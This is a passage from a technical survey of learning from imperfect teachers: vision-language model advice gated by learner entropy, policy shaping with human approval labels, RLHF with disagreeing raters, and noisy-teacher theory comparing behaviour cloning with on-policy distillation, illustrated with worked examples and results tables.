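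SAGE therefore applies PPO's policy update only to the steps the learner chose, and uses behaviour cloning for the teacher's steps. The value network trains on both kinds of step, because its targets come from the environment's rewards. When reward is sparse, the teacher's steps may include the only successes the learner sees early in training.

SAGE multiplies the cloning loss for each of the teacher's steps by a weight,

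w = min(exp(A/τ), 20),

where A is the estimated advantage of the teacher's action and τ, the temperature, is 0.5. The exponential weight comes from *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020). A very high temperature would make all the weights equal and give plain cloning.

| Estimated advantage | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20 |

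An action with an advantage of 1 thus counts about 55 times as much as one with an advantage of −1. But before the first success, the value network cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones, so all the weights are close to 1 and the learner copies good and bad advice alike.

### How copying a mistake stops the queries

Bonetta and colleagues warn that cloning a wrong action can make the learner confident in it and less likely to query the teacher in similar states. The weights slow this down but can't reverse it, because they are never negative. Suppose the teacher always recommends going left in a state where the goal lies to the right. While the learner's entropy is above the threshold, the teacher chooses every action there, so going left is the only action the learner can copy. The probability of going left rises until the entropy falls below the threshold and the queries stop.

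PPO can then correct the mistake, but only if the learner tries another action and earns a reward. When the learner gains control, it still takes other actions about a third of the time with a threshold of 0.75, but only about 7% of the time with a threshold of 0.25.

This confidence can become extreme. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to protect a simulated network of 13 computers. Its teacher was a language model that recommended one action at a time and had scored 45.5 out of 100 on a test of such decisions. After 80 episodes of learning only from this teacher, the agent gave a single action a probability of 99.96%. An agent that learned from reward alone gave its most likely action a probability of 22% after 100 episodes and 55% after 10,000.

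The advice helped at first, but the guided agent's rewards later became unstable, especially between episodes 5,200 and 6,600. Tholl and colleagues think the overconfident policy was a likely cause. They then converted the language model's output into a probability for every action, and the agent learned from those probabilities instead. After the guidance ended, its average reward was about 68, compared with 59 with single-action advice. It also reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than an agent without a teacher, though both ended at a similar level.

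Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, guard against overconfidence differently. Their learner skips the cloning update when it already prefers the suggested action. It also stops using the advice after a fixed number of steps, usually 30,000, whether or not it has become confident.

### Results on seven tasks

In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with holes. The map changes each episode, and the agent never slips. In EZPoints, it uses the numbers on two cards to build a formula that equals 12. In CardMaze, it must pick the card that matches another card's suit, five times in a row. Fetch, GoToDoor and LavaGap are navigation tasks in a small grid world, and ALFWorld is the set of household tasks.

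The teacher was Qwen3.5-27B, except in ALFWorld, where it was Gemma3-27B. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or 40,000 in ALFWorld, and the learners then acted without a teacher in situations they had not seen. Two of the baselines query the teacher at every training step. LVLM2P gets a probability for each action, while DAgger gets the best action. DAgger ran for only 25,000 steps. The table gives the average peak return over three runs.

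| Task | PPO alone | Teacher alone | LVLM2P | DAgger | SAGE | SAGE with oracle | Steps on which SAGE queried the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.697 | 1.7% |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | −2.868 | −3.970 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 1.2% |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 13.3% |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.456 | 2.7% |
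| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.147 | 0.268 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.688 | 0.945 | 2.0% |
| ALFWorld | 0.111 | 0.108 | – | – | 0.150 | 0.100 | 26.9% |

SAGE's advantage over PPO was large only on CardMaze. On FrozenLake, the standard deviation across runs was larger than SAGE's average return. On Fetch, the teacher did more than twice as well alone as the learner it trained. The last column understates the teacher's influence because it leaves out the steps on which SAGE reused a stored answer.

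On CardMaze, the learner solved a task that its teacher never completed. One possible reason is that the teacher's errors were mostly random. A teacher that is right half the time gets five cards in a row right only 3% of the time, but a learner that copies its most common answer could be right every time. DAgger's result supports this explanation, because it reached 0.993 without using any reward, so the teacher's answers alone must have contained enough information. SAGE's main benefit on this task was therefore that it needed fewer queries, about 13,000 compared with DAgger's 25,000.

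The oracle is a rule-based program that replaces the vision-language model. SAGE with the oracle solved EZPoints and did far better on FrozenLake, so poor advice was the main problem there. SAGE did worse with the oracle than with the model on CardMaze, but the oracle's average and standard deviation (0.574) are consistent with two successful runs and one failed run. After 5 million steps, SAGE with the oracle had solved or nearly solved FrozenLake, EZPoints and CardMaze, while PPO alone was still near zero on all three.

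A model's own score does not show how well it will teach. When acting alone on EZPoints, Gemma3-27B scored −3.4 and Qwen scored 0.175. But the learner that Gemma taught reached the maximum score of 10, while the one that Qwen taught stayed at 0.

### Training without the weights or without cloning

Replacing the weighted loss with plain cloning made no consistent difference. Plain cloning scored higher on FrozenLake and GoToDoor and slightly lower on CardMaze, Fetch and LavaGap, but these differences were all within the variation between runs. Bonetta and colleagues therefore call the weighting optional. Its small effect makes sense because on most tasks SAGE makes most of its queries early, when the value network is least informative.

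Without cloning, performance collapsed on all six tasks tested, even with the oracle. On LavaGap, the return was 0, compared with 0.945 for PPO with no teacher. Bonetta and colleagues conclude that the learner must clone the teacher's actions as well as execute them.

Separating the teacher's steps from the learner's may explain part of this collapse. An untrained policy is almost uniform, so the teacher chooses nearly every action at the start. If PPO trains only on the learner's own steps and there is no cloning, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

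An earlier version of the method, from Merler, Bonetta and Magnini's *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, avoided this problem. It used the same entropy threshold but no cloning, and let PPO treat the teacher's actions as the learner's own. On one fixed FrozenLake map, the learner reached an almost perfect score in all five runs, even though the teacher could not solve the map. The learner stopped querying the teacher after about 18,000 steps. PPO without a teacher stayed near zero in some runs. Executing advice can therefore help without cloning, at least when the learner can memorise the map.

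### Random advice and the failure on LavaGap

Bonetta and colleagues also trained SAGE with a teacher that suggested random actions. The learner scored 0 on FrozenLake, EZPoints, CardMaze and LavaGap, 0.059 on Fetch and 0.115 on GoToDoor. None of these scores was better than PPO's, but PPO by itself did well only on LavaGap, where it reliably learns to get past a strip of lava through a single gap.

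| Teacher on LavaGap | Teacher's own return | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | – | 0.945 |
| Oracle | – | 0.945 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.083 | 0.688 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random actions | – | 0.000 |

Qwen caused this damage even though SAGE sent it new queries on only 2% of the steps, mostly at the start of training, when PPO would otherwise have been exploring. If a random teacher's answers vary, copying them keeps the learner uncertain, which leaves the teacher in control. If SAGE keeps reusing a stored answer, the learner becomes confident in an arbitrary action. AC-Teach handled random teachers better in robot control because its critic compared their proposals with the learner's own.

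Longer training might undo some of the harm from bad advice. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) started learners with hand-written advice that varied in quality as language models' advice does. On two easy tasks, bad advice mainly affected early learning, and all the learners reached similar returns within a million steps, ten times as many as SAGE's learners had.

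Bonetta and colleagues say that SAGE is not designed to withstand uninformative or misleading teachers, and that such teachers should not be used. But an engineer may not be able to recognise one in advance. Qwen's own scores would not have helped, since it scored 0 on CardMaze, where it was a very good teacher, and 0.083 on LavaGap, where it was a harmful one. Training a second learner without a teacher, as TGRL does, would have revealed the harm on LavaGap.

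### Uncertainty doesn't show that the teacher can help

SAGE's gate measures only the learner's uncertainty, so it can open when the teacher has no useful advice. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar gate to learners that had finished training on 8-by-8 FrozenLake maps. On unfamiliar 4-by-4 maps, these learners never reached the goal by themselves, and the gate triggered a query to a language model at every step. The average reward was 0.95 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.00 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

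Entropy can also be high when the learner doesn't need help. If three of four moves are equally good and the learner gives each of the three a probability of one third, Ĥ is 0.79. With a threshold of 0.75, SAGE would query the teacher even though any of the three moves would do.

Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the teacher's uncertainty instead. Their agent draws its action from

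(1 − H) × teacher's probabilities + H × learner's probabilities,

where H is the normalised entropy of the teacher's advice. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, the agent succeeded in 99.9% of episodes, compared with 94.0% for a version that did not estimate the teacher's uncertainty in this way. However, they used only one random seed, and they had first trained the teacher on a planner's solutions until it matched the planner 99% of the time. The rule would offer little protection against a teacher that is confidently wrong.

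### Querying when the answer is likely to be worth its cost

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, from September 2026, takes both the learner and the teacher into account. To judge whether a call to the language model is worth its cost, the agent predicts what answers it might get, whether it would follow each one, and how much return would result.

Suppose the agent's own action is worth 0.40. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the model will suggest an action worth 0.50 and a 40% chance that it will suggest one the agent would reject. The expected gain from querying is 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.06. Subtracting a 0.02 margin for error leaves 0.04, which exceeds the 0.01 penalty for querying, so the agent queries. If no likely answer would change the agent's action, the expected gain is zero and the agent does not query, however uncertain it is.

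The table compares this rule with three others on two navigation tasks. The adviser was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The returns are averages over 20 runs, and the calls are totals for 60 episodes.

| When the agent queries | GoToObj return | GoToObj calls | GoToLocal return | GoToLocal calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
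| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the predicted value is high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

On GoToObj, only one of the three querying rules, the value-based one, did better than never asking. On GoToLocal, the advice brought no measurable benefit, but the agent still made 59 calls. It also made about 90 calls in another task that it could solve without help.

Even the gain on GoToObj may depend little on when the agent calls the teacher. Another agent that made the same number of calls on a fixed schedule early in training got statistically indistinguishable results, and random timing was clearly worse in only one of four comparisons. The benefit seems to come mainly from making few calls, and it was no longer significant by episode 500.

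The margin for error is another weakness. The margin that satisfies the method's guarantee was about 2.14, which was so large that the agent never queried. The agent in the table used a much smaller margin, estimated from simulated trials. In situations where advice was predicted to help, that margin covered the actual error only 47% of the time, against a target of 90%. Calibrating the margin separately for those situations raised coverage to 85% but did not clearly improve the agent's return.

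## Human teachers who err, disagree or cannot show the best action

SAGE's learner sent its teacher about 13,000 queries on CardMaze, far more than most people would be willing to answer. People also make mistakes that depend on the situation, and two people may judge the same action by different standards. Some can't demonstrate the best action because their joystick doesn't allow it. Methods for human teachers therefore try to learn as much as possible from a few judgements and to estimate how much to trust each person.

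### Turning approval into a probability

One of the easiest questions to ask a person is whether the learner's last action was right or wrong. Many methods convert the answer into an extra reward, such as +1 or −1, but the size of that reward is a guess, and a bad guess can do harm. In tests for *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), learners with such rewards sometimes got stuck in endless loops. The paper's method, Advise, instead treats the answers as evidence about which action is best.

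Let C be the person's consistency, which is the probability that a label is correct, and let d be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is right is then

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

| Consistency C | d = −1 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
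| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

A person whose labels are right half the time gives the learner no information. Someone who is right 20% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, provided the learner knows to reverse the less accurate person's labels.

This formula treats each action separately. If the person has a single best action in mind, approval of one action also counts against the others. Each net approval then multiplies an action's weight by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. If there are four possible actions and the only feedback is two approvals of one of them, that action has a probability of 16/19, or 84%.

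The learner also has a policy of its own, based on the task's reward. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and experience so far gives the better one a probability of 0.3. Two approvals from a person with C = 0.8 raise this to 0.87. As the learner gains experience, its own probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 and can outweigh the person's feedback.

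Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise had the largest gain over a learner without feedback, at 0.77 of the maximum reward in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The next-best method gained 0.58 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger. With labels on half the actions and C = 0.8, Advise did best in Frogger but worse than another method in Pac-Man. Across all their tests, Advise never did noticeably worse than the learner without feedback, while each of the other three methods did at least once.

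### When the learner misjudges its teacher

Advise needs a value for C, which an engineer can only guess for a new person. Griffith and colleagues tried wrong values with a simulated teacher whose true C was 0.8. A learner that assumed 0.55 did little better than one without feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare and few other labels can outweigh a mistake.

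A larger misjudgement is much more harmful. Suppose the person is right only 20% of the time and the learner assumes 80%. In ten labels on the best action, the person will on average approve twice and disapprove eight times, so d = −6. The learner puts the odds at 4,096 to 1 against the best action. With the correct value of C, 0.2, the same labels would give odds of 4,096 to 1 in its favour.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate each person's C, the probability that their label is correct, during training by comparing their labels with what the learner has learned from reward. If the learner thinks an action is 90% likely to be the best, an approval counts as 0.9 of a correct label and a disapproval as 0.1. In Pac-Man, they simulated eight teachers with values of C between 0.2 and 0.9,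 and all the estimates converged to the true values. Teachers with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 were about equally useful. When the learner instead assumed 0.8 for everyone, feedback from teachers with a very different C severely harmed learning.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner given the correct fixed value of C did better than one that had to estimate it. The estimate also depends on an independent reward. With two possible actions and no reward, the learner could not distinguish a person who is usually right from one who is usually wrong.

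A single C per person doesn't capture how that person's accuracy varies between states. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time in half the states and 35% of the time in the other half, for an average of 65%. The learner would multiply the odds by 1.9 for each net approval in every state, but the correct factor is 19 in the first half and 0.54 in the second. It would therefore give too little weight to the good advice, and in the second half it would count approval as evidence for an action when it is evidence against it. Yamagata and colleagues leave separate estimates for groups of states to future work.

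The formula also assumes that errors are independent. With C = 0.8, five approvals give a probability of 99.9%. But if a person who misjudges an action in some state would repeat that mistake every time, five approvals are no more evidence than one, and the probability should still be 80%. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that someone who has misjudged an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

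### Twenty-six people against a simulated teacher

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. The learner assumed that C was 0.7. The simulated teacher judged the same recordings, approving an action only if it matched a strategy that always won. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games of training on two boards.

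| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

To the researchers' surprise, people were better teachers than the program. The program judged moves by only one winning strategy and rejected good moves that belonged to another, while people accepted moves from several strategies. Extra feedback would not have averaged out the program's errors, because they came from this narrow standard.

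The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time, and the instructions about silence affected the quality of the labels they did give. Those who thought silence meant approval gave feedback no better than the program's.

People can label only a small share of a learner's actions, so it matters which ones they are asked about. After each episode, Erskine and colleagues' learner asks only about the actions whose merit is most uncertain, given the rewards and earlier labels. They tested it on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the learner sets insulin doses and four simulated teachers are right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The adult patient's blood glucose was in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 89% with feedback on the most uncertain ones. For the child, the figures were 37%, 50% and 54%. Most of the gain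 therefore came from having any feedback at all. In FrozenLake, asking about the most uncertain actions made little difference on an open map but helped on one where every route led through narrow gaps.

### Advice from someone who is unsure

People often know how sure they are, and a learner can use that information. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) had an adviser rate states before training. They developed the method for software that edits engineering models but tested it on a 12-by-12 FrozenLake map in which a fifth of the cells were holes.

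The adviser rates a cell from −2 to +2, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The method combines the rating with the agent's initial policy, in which each of the four moves has a probability of 25%. If a move leads to a cell rated −2, its probability falls to 0 when u = 0, to about 14% when u = 0.4 and to 22% when u = 0.8. The agent then learns from reward as usual.

The experiment varied the share of cells that received advice. A program with full knowledge of the map rated either every cell or only the holes and the goal, which made up 20% of the map. A person rated either 10% of the cells (about 14) or 5% (about 7). The agent received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal, for a maximum of 10,000 over 10,000 episodes. Without advice, its total reward was 698. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

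| Uncertainty u | Program, 100% of cells | Program, 20% | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

With no uncertainty, the agent did almost as well with advice from a person who rated about 14 well-chosen cells as with advice from a program that rated all 144. All four sets of advice brought a statistically significant gain up to an uncertainty of u = 0.4, and none did at u = 0.6 or above. But the averages at 0.6 were still three to seven times what the agent earned without advice, so the lack of significance probably reflects large differences between runs.

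The adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the experimenters set u artificially. The experiment therefore measures how much the agent loses when it gives correct advice less weight. It doesn't test an adviser who is unsure and sometimes wrong, in which case a high u would protect the agent from bad advice.

### A demonstrator limited by a joystick

A person may know what a robot should do but be unable to show it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the controls restrict the demonstrator. In one example, a person uses a game controller that can move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, though the arm can move along all three at once. Ranking or filtering the demonstrations would not help, because none of them contains the best movement.

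One method ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns from the states how near each one is to the goal. A state n steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1, and the robot's reward for each step is the increase in this value. An earlier method did the same but gave a value near zero to any state the demonstrations did not contain, so it penalised shortcuts through such states.

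Li and colleagues fill in the missing values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose δ = 0.95, and the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it after four moves, 8 steps from the goal. The method spaces the distances evenly along the shortcut:

| Position on the shortcut | Start | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned distance to the goal | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
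| Value | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The robot gains 0.30 in four moves rather than the 12 needed on the demonstrated path, and discounting makes the quicker gain worth more. Under the earlier method, it would have lost 0.36 on its first move off the path.

The method interpolates only between states with high-confidence value estimates, measuring confidence with dropout, as AC-Teach does. It also phases in the interpolated values gradually. Without this gradual phase-in, the robot failed to learn a simulated picking task because it relied too heavily on early estimates.

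In a grid where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, the demonstration took 32 steps, while the shortest possible path took 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, and none of the other methods beat the demonstrator. In a maze, the new method needed about 100 steps, compared with 113 for the earlier method and 264 for the demonstrator. Penalizing the earlier method slightly for every step did not close the gap.

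The largest gain came on a physical robot arm that had to grasp a cube and lift it slightly. A behaviour clone, which moved one axis at a time like its teachers, took 100 seconds. The new method took 12 seconds (11 in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026). However, the task was simple, with only three starting positions for the cube.

The robot can surpass its teachers here without an independent reward because their only mistakes are in how they reach the goal. If they had all put the cube in the wrong place, the learned reward would have trained the robot to put it there faster. The method also needs a task with a clear end state, so it doesn't suit much of what people ask language models to do.

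### One reward for raters who disagree

When a task has no reward and no clear end state, engineers often show people two results and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict the choices, and the learner maximises its output. Language model developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual assumption is that a rater prefers result y to result y′ with probability

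σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This model assumes that all raters share one reward function r, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and it treats any disagreement as random noise. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a detailed answer and 40% always prefer a brief one. The fitted rewards then differ by 0.41, the same as if every rater chose the detailed answer 60% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as disagreement shrinking the margin between the two answers. A language model that maximises the fitted reward will give everyone the detailed answer, including the 40% who prefer a brief one.

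People's choices are hard to predict from other people's. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants in PRISM, an international survey of preferences about language models. The model correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by participants not in its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors surely come from flaws in the model rather than differences between people, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement directly.

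Disagreement can have several causes, which call for different remedies. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters may interpret a question differently or hold different values, and more than one answer may be acceptable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels reflect no preference, because the rater had no opinion but had to choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that one person's standard may shift with their state while they work. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove such a shift, but researchers could look for it using the timestamps that many datasets include.

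Raters also use scales differently. In PRISM, participants scored answers from 0 to 100, and some used the whole range while others stayed within a narrow band. Raj keeps one shared reward model but fits a separate slope and offset for each person to convert the model's output into that person's scores. Because each person gave few scores, the method shrinks these estimates towards the average for all participants, with more shrinkage for less certain estimates.

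Fitting a positive slope and an offset for each person, with a pull towards the average, reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%) across 1,394 people. Without the pull, the error was 23.7. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset cannot change which of two answers scores higher. The method therefore corrects for strict and generous raters but cannot represent two people who want different answers.

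*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows raters to rank results differently. The method multiplies the difference in reward by a trust value for each rater, which it learns together with the reward. A positive value means the rater agrees with the learned reward, a value near zero means the rater's labels look random, and a negative value means the method reverses them. This resembles estimating C in policy shaping, except that here no independent reward shows who is right. Reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value would fit the labels equally well.

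The method learns whichever of the two versions the majority of raters supports. It starts with a reward of zero and trusts all raters equally, so its first updates follow the larger group. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who always preferred the worse result, it found the correct reward every time. With these numbers reversed, it never did.

When one in four raters was adversarial, a simulated robot arm swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts. With the best competing method, which is designed to filter out bad labels one by one, the arm succeeded about half as often. An adversarial rater could be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with two reliable raters and 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random raters with an adversarial one raised the return from 263 to 533.

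All these raters were programs that shared one true reward. Hosseini and colleagues warn that among people with different values, the method could override a legitimate minority view. If three raters preferred detailed answers and the fourth consistently chose brief ones, the method could treat each vote for brevity as evidence for detail.

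## A noisy expert and no reward: cloning against on-policy distillation

Hosseini and colleagues' method can spot a contrary rater only because most other raters disagree with that person. A learner with one teacher and no reward has nobody to compare the teacher with. But if the teacher's mistakes are random, the learner can still find the right action by collecting many labels and following the most common one. The number of labels it needs depends on whether the teacher labels situations from its own attempts or from the learner's. In a long task, learning from recordings of the teacher can take billions of times more data than having the teacher label the learner's attempts.

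### How on-policy distillation works

Developers often train a small language model on answers that a larger one wrote. This is behaviour cloning, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess engine grading each of a player's own moves, cloning to watching a grandmaster, and reinforcement learning to hearing only who won.

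The score for each token is

log p_T(token) − log p_L(token),

where p_T and p_L are the probabilities that the teacher and the learner give it after the same text. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

On-policy distillation can take less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on a 2024 mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

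On average, the score is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the teacher's. Forward KL swaps the two models:

Reverse KL = Σₐ p_L(a) log [p_L(a)/p_T(a)]

Forward KL = Σₐ p_T(a) log [p_T(a)/p_L(a)]

The sums run over all possible next tokens a. Both divergences are zero only if the two models agree exactly, but they penalise different kinds of disagreement. Suppose the teacher picks a certain wrong token 20% of the time and the learner picks it 0.1% of the time. Forward KL is 0.88, because the learner almost never picks a token the teacher often picks. Reverse KL is only 0.22, because it mainly penalises tokens the learner picks and the teacher avoids.

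### Why should it beat cloning at all?

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning a good expert is optimal in theory if the learner's model can represent the expert. Yet on-policy distillation often does better in practice. Viano and colleagues attribute this to learners being too small to represent their teachers, which explains many cases but not all. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports a test in which the teacher and learner were the same size. The teacher solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the learner started at 14.4%. Learners trained on their own answers did better than those trained on a fixed set, and also overtook the teacher.

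Sriraman and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the teacher is noisy. In their model, the learner can query only a mixture,

π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) · π*(a|s) + η · ν(a|s),

where π* is a good expert, ν is the noise and η is the noise level. The learner never sees a reward, but its performance is judged against π*, not against the teacher. A language model fits this description if it usually knows the right token but sometimes samples a poor one.

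### Recordings that break off, and labels that don't

Let ε be the permitted difference between the learner's trajectories and the good expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. (It is a squared Hellinger distance. If the good expert is deterministic and total reward lies between 0 and R, the learner loses at most 4Rε.) For a task with H steps and N candidate policies, Sriraman and colleagues prove that when the good expert is deterministic, cloning succeeds with a number of trajectories of order

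(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log N / ε.

With η = 0.05, the first factor is about 190 at H = 100 and 1.5 × 10¹¹ at H = 500. It is this large even though the cloning method is given the exact values of η and ν and corrects for them. Without that correction, a perfect copy of the teacher would complete 100 steps without noise only 0.6% of the time.

One of the paper's constructions shows why no other method based on recordings can avoid the exponential growth. Two candidate policies act identically until the last of H steps, where they choose differently. Any noisy action before that leads to a dead end, where the candidates also act identically. Only a recording with no noisy action before the last step can help identify the right candidate, and the probability of such a recording is (1 − η)^(H−1). With η = 0.05, that is one recording in 160 at H = 100 and one in 130 billion at H = 500.

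An on-policy learner executes its own actions and records the action the teacher would have taken as a label. An error from the teacher's noise therefore makes one label wrong but doesn't take the learner off the route. In this construction, the learner reaches the last step every time, and each label it collects there has a 97.5% chance of being correct.

How much this helps in general depends on the good expert. For any expert and known noise, the paper's algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) needs a number of trajectories of order

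H² log N / (ε²(1 − η)²).

Growth in proportion to H is unavoidable in the worst case, so at most one of the two factors of H could be removed. For a deterministic expert, a variant called NAILGUN needs a number of order

log N / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²),

which does not depend on H. Here α is an upper limit on the noise level and ρ is the largest share of the noise that falls on any one action. The learner needs to know these two limits but not η or ν.

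The table compares the bounds for η = α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, leaving out constants. The first two rows are multiples of log N/ε, and the last two are multiples of log N/ε².

| Good expert and method | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, cloning | 3 | 190 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Deterministic, on-policy labels | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Any, cloning | 38 | 3,500 | 2.9 × 10¹² |
| Any, on-policy labels | 440 | 11,000 | 280,000 |

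On-policy labels have a smaller bound than cloning at every task length when the expert is deterministic. For an arbitrary expert, their bound is smaller only in tasks of more than about 130 steps, so the theory gives no reason to prefer them in shorter tasks.

NAILGUN works by weighted voting. All the candidate policies start with equal weight, and the learner takes the action with the most total weight. After each trajectory, the algorithm multiplies a candidate's weight by a constant (about 44 with these numbers) once for every label the candidate would have predicted. Whenever the learner makes a mistake anywhere on a trajectory, the good expert's share of the weight tends to rise by a factor that does not depend on the trajectory's length. With a million candidates, the learner is expected to make mistakes on at most about 30 training trajectories, whether each has 100 steps or 500.

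### From the theorem to a training loss

Sriraman and colleagues turned the idea into a loss for their experiments, because a language model is not a list of candidates. The learner writes its answer greedily, always picking its most likely token. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's and the learner's next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. In the forward version, the teacher samples one token at each point and the learner trains to predict it. This amounts to behaviour cloning one step at a time, on text the learner wrote.

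Standard on-policy distillation differs because the learner samples its tokens at random and so adds its own mistakes. The teacher's labels after a mistake may be less useful. The practical loss doesn't use η or ν, so the experiments test the idea behind the theorems more than the theorems themselves.

In the first experiment, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. At each total, the teacher wrote a random digit with probability η, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. With η = 0.2, only 0.3% of the teacher's recordings were entirely correct, or roughly 9,000 of the 3 million available.

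With η = 0, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' result predicts. With η = 0.2, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both versions of standard on-policy distillation failed.

This type of noise is especially hard on methods that sample from the learner, because the teacher becomes useless after any wrong total, including one the learner produced. Standard distillation with forward KL stayed near chance even with η = 0, when only the learner's own sampling could cause errors. A real teacher might be able to continue correctly from a wrong total. NAIL could still solve the noisy task when the learner sampled at a low temperature. Mild noise in the recordings even helped cloning in some shorter tasks, perhaps because it showed the learner a wider range of situations.

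The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, and the learner had 270 million. The noise came from raising the teacher's temperature, which flattens its probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and a thousand others share the remaining 10% equally. At temperature 4, the first token's probability falls to about 1%, although it is still the most likely. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

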